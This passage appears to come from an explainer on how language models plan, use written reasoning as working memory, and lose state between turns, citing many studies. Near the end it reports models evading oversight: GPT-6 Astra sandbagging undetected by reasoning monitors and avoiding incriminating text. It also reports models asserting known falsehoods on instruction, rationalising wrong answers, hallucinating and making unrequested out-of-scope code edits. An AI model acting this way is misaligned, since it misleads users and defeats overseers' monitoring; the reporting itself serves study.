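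Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reached a similar result with four smaller models, of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Steering at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one Gemma 2 setup, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line kept its original rhyme. With "around" injected, a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." Patching the whole vector at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not a refutation of it.

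Most open models seem to take the rhyme from the first line's last word. They could do this by improvising, since a model can look back at that word when it nears the end of the next line. Hanna and Ameisen traced this process in Qwen3. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line end make it attend to the end of the first line, and it uses the sound there to produce a rhyming word.

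Whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme is disputed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion weights. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they took the average vector at the end of lines of each kind and added

$$\mathbf s=1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{\mathbf x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

at that one position. In most models the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without steering, and the middle of the line changed as well. One model's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

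Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete what was left. All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, though the middle of the second line was the only remaining clue to it. They conclude that even models with a billion weights plan ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen's test of Qwen3 gave a different result. Their steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, about 40% of the time in the model with 14 billion weights, which rhymed successfully about 60% of the time without steering. But the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written under steering than from the original line. They left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the middle of the line. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found that the attention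 heads carrying the rhyme mostly affect the output towards the end of the line. These results would be consistent if most open models prepare for a rhyme only a few words ahead, too late to shape the whole line as Claude did.

### Articles, verbs and code

Preparation just one word ahead is easier to demonstrate. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave such sentences to five Qwen3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

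The larger models had features for the planned noun that were active before the article. Suppressing those features made the models miss "an" more often. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activations by five often corrected the error, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These two smaller models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

A similar test used verbs that had to agree with a number that came after them. If the prompt says there were 5 dogs and 4 left, the model should continue "Now there is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", because the number didn't influence the verb in time.

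Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked at programming and studied Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. They counted a feature as a plan only if it pointed to a later token and suppressing the feature changed the next token and the tokens in between, and removed the later token. On the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

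The same model sometimes did plan when writing code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, leaving out the "1" and producing a program that failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

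Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model is always given the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If it would have chosen "a" where the text has "an", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output, may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from any word it chose badly. Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than today's leading models, which also undergo extensive reinforcement learning, so the results may understate how much current models plan.

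### How far ahead plans reach

On ordinary text, the accuracy of Ma and Rui's probes at predicting later tokens fell with every additional token of distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. Yet the probes could detect a couplet's rhyme word at the line break, which is also about eight tokens earlier on average. How far ahead the information reaches therefore depends on whether the task requires it.

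Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks directly, using models the size of the smallest GPT-3. They compressed all the vectors from the prompt into a single code *A*, and the vector that determines a later token into another code *B*. They then measured how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

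The mutual information between the prompt's vectors and a later token is zero when the two are unrelated. On text from an artificial grammar, the vectors carried about a fifth as much information about the token ten places further on as about the next one. The information did not fade this way on a path-finding task, in which the prompt listed the connections in a network of points and the model had to write a route from start to goal. On short routes, the vectors revealed more about the second stop than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

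Each map had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no stops along the way. When the model answered correctly, its vectors carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. The model may weigh several plans before choosing one, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model's vectors may also reveal valid alternatives simply because they represent the relations in the environment, here the map. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test whether altering the information about the unused route changes the answer.

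### False first steps

A plan can also change while the model is writing. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that a human-written prompt leaves a model relatively uncertain about what should follow, so its first words mostly reflect its general expectations. They argue that as the model adds its own text, the context becomes more like what it would produce itself, and it settles into a plan that fits the request better.

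Yan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). In one experiment, each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. Early in a list, the vector at a comma was a poor predictor of what the model would write eight tokens later. By the end, it explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. They interpret this as a plan taking effect. But the models always picked the most probable token, which can lead to repetition, and a repetitive list would be just as easy to predict without a plan.

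The other experiment had a known right answer, because the models had to continue a series of 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed mean. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. Its later numbers moved towards the correct mean, sometimes overshooting on the way. Of the seven means tested, Llama's first number was significantly off for six and Qwen's for four.

The explanation has weaker support than the effect. If unfamiliar text causes the bias, a model that continues its own numbers should start closer to the mean. When Llama did this, its first number was significantly closer in three of the seven cases but significantly further away in two. Qwen showed no significant difference. Yan and colleagues also didn't test free text.

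A bad start does more harm in an answer that opens with "Yes" than in a list of random numbers, because every later pass reads that word and the model can't delete it. If the "Yes" is wrong, the model has to contradict itself or find reasons for it. Writing out reasoning before the answer helps only if the model hasn't already settled on an answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They regard this as internal planning too, since the answer came first and shaped the reasoning.

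A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* also compared planning a rhyme to one of the post's mathematical examples, in which Claude settles on a number and then finds steps that reach it. The mechanism that lets a model write toward a chosen rhyme can also lead it to construct a coherent argument for a wrong answer. Reasoning that fits the answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

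### Why a rhyme is not a project

The couplet experiments test an easy kind of planning. The model has to pick one rhyming word, which the first line narrows to a short list, and reach it in about eight tokens. The experiments don't test the planning needed for something like an office move, where the planner has to work out which steps depend on which, keep track of what each one changes, and revise the rest if the lease falls through.

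The ability to plan a rhyme may not extend even to other short tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 contribute little when a model prepares the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn to plan separately for each common task, without a general mechanism.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many dependent planning steps a model can carry out within a single forward pass. The tasks again involved finding paths through networks, and the models learned from the final answers alone. Tiny models trained from scratch managed three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. A strategy learned on problems of up to five steps still worked on problems of up to eight, so finding a strategy seems harder than carrying it out.

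These gains are small for such an increase in size, which fits the idea that a fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can work through in one forward pass. A project with dozens of dependent steps needs a plan outside the forward pass, written as text that the model can reread and correct. Planning benchmarks test how well models produce these plans.

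## Written reasoning as working memory

A model can send a result from its late layers back to its first layers by writing it down, because the next forward pass takes in the written token at the bottom layer. Written text therefore works as memory, since later passes can look up anything in the context window. It also allows longer calculations, because the model can apply all its layers again to the earlier result.

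A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can run about 60,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 for an immediate answer. But only the chosen token gets back to the first layer, and a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, so the model has to spell out a long intermediate result over several tokens. The stored keys and values hold much more information, but it can only move to higher layers at later positions.

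### A multiplication with and without its lines

The product 347 × 289 is 100,283. A model that answers at once has to write the leftmost digits first, and those depend on the rest of the calculation. For example, 347 × 288 is 99,936, so raising the last digit of the second number by one changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1. The model must multiply 347 by 200, by 80 and by 9, add the results and work out every carry before it writes anything.

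A model that writes out its working can do this instead:

$$\begin{aligned}347\times 200&=69{,}400\\347\times 80&=27{,}760\\69{,}400+27{,}760&=97{,}160\\347\times 9&=3{,}123\\97{,}160+3{,}123&=100{,}283\end{aligned}$$

When it starts the last line, both numbers are already in the text and only one addition is left.

A model does not strictly need to write out the steps of a multiplication, because multiplication is in TC0, the class of problems that a fixed number of layers can solve. GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps. But to answer immediately, a model must have learned to do many small operations in parallel. Writing out the work requires only short steps, which are common in the training text.

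### What the number of steps changes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. For a question of length *n* and *t*(*n*) written steps, they proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. TIME is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many moves, and SPACE is the set it can solve with about that much memory. So a transformer can carry out one move of the machine with one written token, but a transformer that writes *t*(*n*) tokens can solve only problems that a computer with about that much memory can also solve.

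The proof of the first half uses the transformer's text as memory for simulating a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote in one move and which way the head went. The next move depends on what is in the cell under the head, which the transformer finds by searching its own text for the machine's last visit to that cell.

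Attention makes this search awkward because it computes averages. A head location *x* worked out at position *i* comes out as *x*/*i*, so the same cell looks different from different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal get rid of the denominator with layer normalization, an operation that transformers already contain, which centres a vector and scales it to a fixed length. Applied to (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*), it gives the same vector φ for every *i*. The match between two cells *q* and *k* is then

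$$\phi_q\cdot\phi_k=\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. Cells 3 and 4 score 0.997, close enough that ordinary attention would tend to blend them. The proof therefore assumes an idealized attention that puts all its weight on the best match, along with a slightly more flexible kind of layer normalization. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions.

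How much a model gains from written reasoning depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the question. With logarithmic growth, a question of 1,000 tokens gets about 10 steps and one of a million gets about 20. The 2023 proof left open whether that many steps could raise the limit on what a model can solve from TC0 to L, the problems solvable with memory that grows like log *n*, but the pair's 2025 work on depth ruled that out.

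Letting the number of written steps grow in proportion to the question's length makes a clear difference. A model can then follow a ball under five cups through any number of swaps by writing down the ball's position after each swap. More generally, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. No transformer can simulate every finite automaton without writing out steps, unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal. A linear number of steps still wouldn't be enough to parse every nested grammar of the kind that defines programming languages, unless parsing can be done much faster than with any known method.

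If the number of steps grows with the square of the input length *n* (a million steps for 1,000 tokens), a transformer can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, those solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model so many times would probably be impractical. Like their result on layers, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist.

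### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Maxwell Nye and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". The models improved at tasks such as adding long numbers and tracing what a short program does. Jason Wei and colleagues showed, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), that large models didn't need the extra training. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM on a set of school word problems from 18% to 57%. Those problems are now too easy to distinguish between the leading models.

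Prompted models copied the form of a worked solution. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have instead used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models trained this way as learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers by reinforcement learning on network problems and saw a small version of this, as the written reasoning gradually grew longer.

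Users of current models mostly set the amount of reasoning with an effort setting. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model always reasons before it replies and that effort is the main control over how much. Developers can still turn reasoning off in its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that with reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, and recommends keeping reasoning on at low effort where possible.

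### What longer reasoning buys

The cleanest evidence comes from tests that keep the model fixed and change only how much it may write. Greenblatt's test of Claude Opus 4.5 compared two settings, an immediate answer and a long stretch of reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested several budgets in between. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, to test Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. They stopped its reasoning after a set number of tokens and took the option it then rated most probable. If the model finished before the limit, they used the answer it gave.

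| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 |
| 512 | 60.0 |
| 2,048 | 70.8 |
| 8,192 | 76.6 |
| No early stop | 76.8 |

Quadrupling the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added less than six points. Half of the model's runs on these questions end on their own within about 1,100 tokens, so a larger budget helps only with the minority of questions that the model has not finished.

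Telling the model about its token budget had little effect. When Carlon and colleagues announced limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on MMLU-Pro stayed between 881 and 929 tokens. Instructing the model to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better, cutting the median from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raising accuracy at the 512-token cutoff from 59.7% to 63.5%. The benefit was no longer clear by 2,048 tokens.

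High effort can reduce accuracy when a program enforces a tight length limit. With OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high effort settings, finished runs at low or medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort runs stopped at the same length, mostly because the high-effort runs hadn't reached an answer yet. High effort could be more accurate when given time to finish. The model's confidence doesn't show that it stopped too soon, since it often gave wrong early answers most of the probability.

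Most published comparisons for the leading commercial models are between effort settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores of 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks drawn from real use of the Cursor editor. The same setting doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning in different models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort did at least as well on coding and office work as Opus 5 at high effort.

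### Repeated runs and majority votes

Written reasoning could make repeated runs either more or less alike. Each token is another random draw, so the reasoning in two runs soon diverges. The runs can still reach the same answer, and a model that checks its work can get back to that answer after a mistake.

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of 70 tasks from scientific research, and it succeeded 52.6% of the time. On about two-thirds of these tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, and on the rest its success rate fell in between. Even a task solved 80% of the time scores low on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure. Because all of these runs used maximum effort, they can't show whether less reasoning would have made the results more or less consistent.

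Taking the most common answer from several runs helps if each run is usually right. Mirtaheri and colleagues identified problems where many short runs can't replace one long one. In their task, a network consists of two separate pieces, and the model has to decide which of two points is in the same piece as a starting point. Suppose each piece is a single path of length 100 and the model can check the neighbours of one point at a time. After 99 checks, it can always give the right answer. After 49 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, and so is a majority vote over many such runs.

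If each run is only slightly more accurate than chance, a majority vote needs many runs to do much better. When each run is right 51% of the time, the vote needs about 460 independent runs to be right two-thirds of the time. At 50.1%, it needs about 46,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that, for a family of networks with forks along the way, the advantage over chance of runs below a certain length shrinks exponentially with the number of forks.

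Those proofs assume the simplified model of reasoning in which each step checks one point's neighbours. Another of their theorems applies directly to transformers, but only to runs whose length stays fixed as the network of points grows. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many such runs can't solve the general task, while one run of polynomial length can. They also tested an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights and found a range in which making up for a small cut in length took a large increase in votes.

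### Where more reasoning makes answers worse

Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one task, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange and asked how many fruits they have. The answer is two, but the question includes an irrelevant detail, such as a 61% chance that the fruits are of a particular variety. Claude models of the time were more easily distracted by such details when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted the details better, but when a question resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution even though it didn't fit.

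In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. When they reasoned for longer, some models relied less on sensible predictors and more on misleading correlations. One plausible reason is that written reasoning stores bad ideas as well as good ones, and the model can attend to them in every later pass.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose this weakness, and the models they tested are now several generations old. But Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, also scores lower at higher effort on more ordinary work. FrontierCode consists of 150 programming tasks taken from real changes to open-source software. On its extended set, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% at medium effort and less at every higher setting.

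Anthropic reports that the share of the model's patches passing the correctness tests kept rising with effort. But at higher effort the model sometimes made small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, and FrontierCode fails any patch that touches files outside the task. Such changes would matter to a maintainer who has to review every changed line, though perhaps not to a user who only wants the bug fixed.

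This problem seems to come more from the model's habits than from long reasoning itself. The previous version, Fable 5, kept improving on FrontierCode as effort rose, and telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced its stray edits.

### Slips, missing facts and unanswerable questions

Suppose a model is calculating 347 × 289 and, when multiplying 347 by 80, fails to carry a 3 and writes 24,760 instead of 27,760. The later lines use the wrong number, so the final answer is 97,283. If the model then calculates 347 × 290 − 347, it gets 100,283. Because the two answers differ, it can go back through its written steps and find the mistake. It needs no information beyond the question to do this check.

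A question about where an obscure chemist was born is different, because the answer can't be calculated. Written reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact stored in its weights, for instance by first bringing up the chemist's university or colleagues. If the fact isn't there, more reasoning can only produce a more elaborate guess or a statement that the model doesn't have the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% with reasoning alone and 65.0% when it could also search the web and run code.

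OpenAI's o3 was a stronger reasoner than the earlier o1 but made more factual errors on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that the models answered from memory. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), o1 got 47% right and made things up 16% of the time, while o3 got 59% right and made things up 33% of the time.

If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% without a definite answer and o3 left 8%. So o3 recalled more facts or guessed better, but it also attempted many more questions. Subtracting the wrong-answer rate from the right-answer rate gives 31 points for o1 and 26 for o3.

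Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one costs a point, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

so it pays only when *p* is above one half. If wrong answers cost nothing, any guess beats abstaining. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers therefore encourages guessing, which may explain part of the increase.

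*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested the same tendency on questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are mathematics problems with necessary information removed. Across 20 datasets, training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at recognizing when to abstain. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the focus of this training.

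In 2026 the trade-off between answering and abstaining is still visible, but it is less harmful. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, on factual questions in 41 subjects without web access. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, as o3 had done compared with o1. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 0.57, which was slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's.

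The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop that large means that o3's result was not the start of a steady decline in reliability. But a model can lower its error rate by knowing more, checking better or declining to answer, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The Anthropic and OpenAI results also compare different models, not the same model with more and less reasoning, so they don't show whether extra reasoning still makes a model less willing to abstain.

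### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The forward pass that begins the answer can attend to the written reasoning, but it can also attend directly to the question, so it doesn't have to rely on the written steps. Qwen3-14B answered half of Carlon's MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no reasoning. When it does reason about those questions, some of the steps may lead to an answer it could have given at the start.

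Carlon and colleagues tested how much the content of the reasoning matters by replacing it with reasoning of the same length from a different question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points in Qwen3-14B and by 18.1 in the smaller gpt-oss model, so the answers depend on what the text contains. Random or shuffled tokens lowered accuracy less, so part of the loss must come from the other question's reasoning misleading the model, and not only from the absence of useful steps. The test replaces the whole text at once, so it can't identify which steps the model used.

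A model can also reason correctly and then give a false answer. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. When the operator's instructions steered it toward claiming, for example, that the moon landing was faked, its reasoning identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm, and it sometimes followed the instructions. More reasoning would not have prevented those false answers, since the model had already reached the correct conclusion.

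Written steps are still useful to anyone who can see them, because a line such as 347 × 80 = 27,760 is right or wrong however the model reached its answer. They are less dependable as a record of what the model was doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning.

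OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its working inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that this risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the theory, since a model has to put some of its working in the text when a calculation has more dependent steps than one pass can handle. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses a rumour that Astra runs its layers repeatedly before each token, which would let it do more steps without writing them down.

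## What is lost from one turn to the next

If a user asks a language model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, the model usually replies that it has one. If it picked a number in hidden reasoning and the program running it keeps that reasoning, the number is still available in the next turn. Otherwise, the text the model receives in the next turn contains no chosen number, so the model has no record of any choice.

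### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used this request to test 17 models. Each conversation contained the request, a fixed reply saying that the model had thought of a number, and one question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked about each number 200 times, always in a new conversation.

A player who has chosen a number says "yes" to that number and "no" to the other nine. If the player chooses the number *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then "yes" is also the answer to the question about *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and so

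$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i=1$$

The rule holds however lopsided the player's preferences are, as long as the player chooses before hearing the question and answers honestly.

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum within 0.05 of zero, so they said "no" to almost every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right. A guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so "no" is more likely to be right for any single question, but it can't be right for all ten. Among the other models, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and one version of GPT-4o reached 1.085.

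A sum far from 1 shows that the model either had no fixed number or did not answer honestly, but a sum near 1 doesn't show that it remembered a number. A model that stores nothing and says "yes" only when the question is about 7 would also have a sum of exactly 1. GPT-4o came close to doing this. With very little sampling randomness, it said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to 6 in 8.5%, and its sum was 0.985. Its sum was also near 1 only for some ranges. It rose to 2.18 when the choice was between 1, 2 and 3, and fell to 0.08 with 20 numbers.

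### An object with 250 questions

In another of their games, the model privately picks an object and answers up to 250 questions that compare the object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A model that says "yes" to that question and later agrees that the object is lighter than a cat has contradicted itself. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini never did.

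Huang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the information it might have been missing.

| What GPT-4o was given | Trials without a contradiction (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13.5 |
| Correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on | 3.0 |
| The name of the object, repeated at every question | 21.0 |
| Both | 27.5 |

They conclude that the main problem is retaining the object. Naming it helped, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of the trials when it had both the object and the rankings, so the missing object explains only part of the failure. Some of the rest may come from the rankings, which list different objects for each property. For example, they rank a guitar by length and a cat by weight, but don't show which is denser. The length of the game matters too, since a 27.5% chance of answering 250 questions without a contradiction works out to a risk of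 only about 0.5% per question.

A third experiment used a magic trick. The model privately chooses four numbers, then follows instructions to repeat them, rearrange them, set one aside and discard the others until one is left. The last number equals the one set aside, whatever the original four were. Without written reasoning, no model named a matching pair more than 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, named a matching pair in all 150 trials, and o3-mini did so in 145.

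The earlier replies in the conversation were a fixed script, so these two models had not kept four numbers in mind since the start. They could choose any four numbers when the final question arrived and then work through the whole trick in writing. That produces a consistent answer without memory of an earlier choice, but only if nothing said earlier depended on the numbers.

### The Hangman proof

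In Hangman, the host picks a secret word, the player guesses letters, and the host shows where each correct letter goes, so the host's earlier replies depend on the secret. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model that sees only the public conversation can't be a proper host.

Their theorem concerns two requirements. Every reply must fit one fixed word, and the conversation must leave more than one word possible until the player's guesses determine the word. They claim that no host can guarantee both if its replies depend only on the conversation *H* and the player's latest message *x*.

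Suppose the board shows _ A _ E, and both CAKE and LATE fit everything said so far. The player guesses K. If the word is CAKE, the host must put K in the third place, and if it is LATE, the host must say there is no K. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives each reply with the same probabilities in both:

$$y\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid H,x)$$

If the model accepts K with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* when the word is CAKE and *q* when the word is LATE. These error probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't be reliably right in both cases. Adding randomness doesn't help, since it changes only *q*.

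The proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation, which isn't always true. A program could convert the player's opening message into a number and look up the word at that place in a dictionary. It stores nothing, but it can repeat the lookup on every turn and get the same word. All its replies fit that word, and a player who doesn't know the rule can't tell which of the words that fit is the secret. This program meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them, so the theorem as stated is too broad. Their argument excludes only a secret that varies independently of the conversation, such as a word drawn at random and never written down.

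A language model could play consistently in the same way if the opening message always led it to the same word. It would have to arrive at that word again on each turn, without writing it down, even as new guesses changed the rest of its input. A fixed preference for 7 is a simple example.

### A private notepad

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models manage this in practice by having four open models host Hangman. They stopped each game after four turns, the first of which only set out the rules, and then continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the board. A model passed if it answered "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the other four, and had not already given the word away.

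They repeated the test with a task closer to real use, in which a model chooses a patient's condition and must keep it hidden while a medical student asks about the patient. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that the two largest models passed.

| Method | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
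| Mem0 | 6 | 8 | 50 | 18 |
| A-Mem | 6 | 2 | 32 | 28 |
| LightMem | 6 | 8 | 38 | 10 |
| MemoryOS | 14 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Notepad, model decides when to rewrite it | 72 | 78 | 50 | 26 |
| Notepad, program has it rewritten at fixed steps | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

A model that answered each of the five questions at random could pass up to about 8% of the time, reaching that rate if it said "yes" to one in five on average. The 12% scores are therefore little evidence that a model remembered a word.

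Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS save information from a conversation and look up relevant pieces before each reply. In Hangman they did no better than the plain model, because the secret word was never in the conversation for them to save. Mem0's notes recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter "h", while the successful notepads contained the word itself. On the diagnosis task, Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 50%, but the other retrieval results were mixed.

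The notepad usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the tokens needed to keep all the reasoning. It worked better when the program required an update than when updates were optional. But having a notepad does not guarantee secrecy. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, passed only 18% of the diagnosis runs with the notepad, and without one it often revealed the condition to the student.

### Which products keep the reasoning

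Many chat products already give the model a private place to write, since users don't see its full reasoning. But the model can use that reasoning on the next turn only if the program sends it back. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman on ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played, but said when pressed that they had no stored word. Gemini's reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY, but when the player guessed A, its reasoning was about JUNGLE, and it replied that the word had no A.

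Newer Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns by default, a change that began in the Opus line with Opus 4.5, according to documentation quoted on Hacker News. Anthropic says that on Claude 5 and later models, reasoning is on by default and its text is hidden unless the developer asks to see it. A secret the model writes in its reasoning can therefore reach the next turn without the user seeing it.

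This still depends on the program that calls the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* tells developers to send earlier replies back unchanged. On the models it covers, each piece of reasoning is tied to everything before it, including the operator's instructions and the list of tools. Anthropic introduced this restriction to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's output, and warns that it may affect programs that compact a conversation or change the tools partway through.

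Elsewhere, the reasoning can get lost between the model and the application. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI's older and widely used Chat Completions interface gave developers no way to send reasoning back, according to the developer of the M2 model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The developer added that many applications built on Anthropic's interface also failed to send the reasoning back, and that this made M2 less reliable in long tasks. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor may also clear old reasoning to save space. The same model can therefore keep a Hangman word in one product and lose it in another.

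### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models also do worse when the conversation contains everything they need, which a missing secret can't explain. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. One school problem asks how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, since he gains only 12 an hour. But the melting is mentioned in the last piece, so a model that answers before then will probably say 3 hours.

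Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message. Scores fell even with only two turns, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no less affected than the others.

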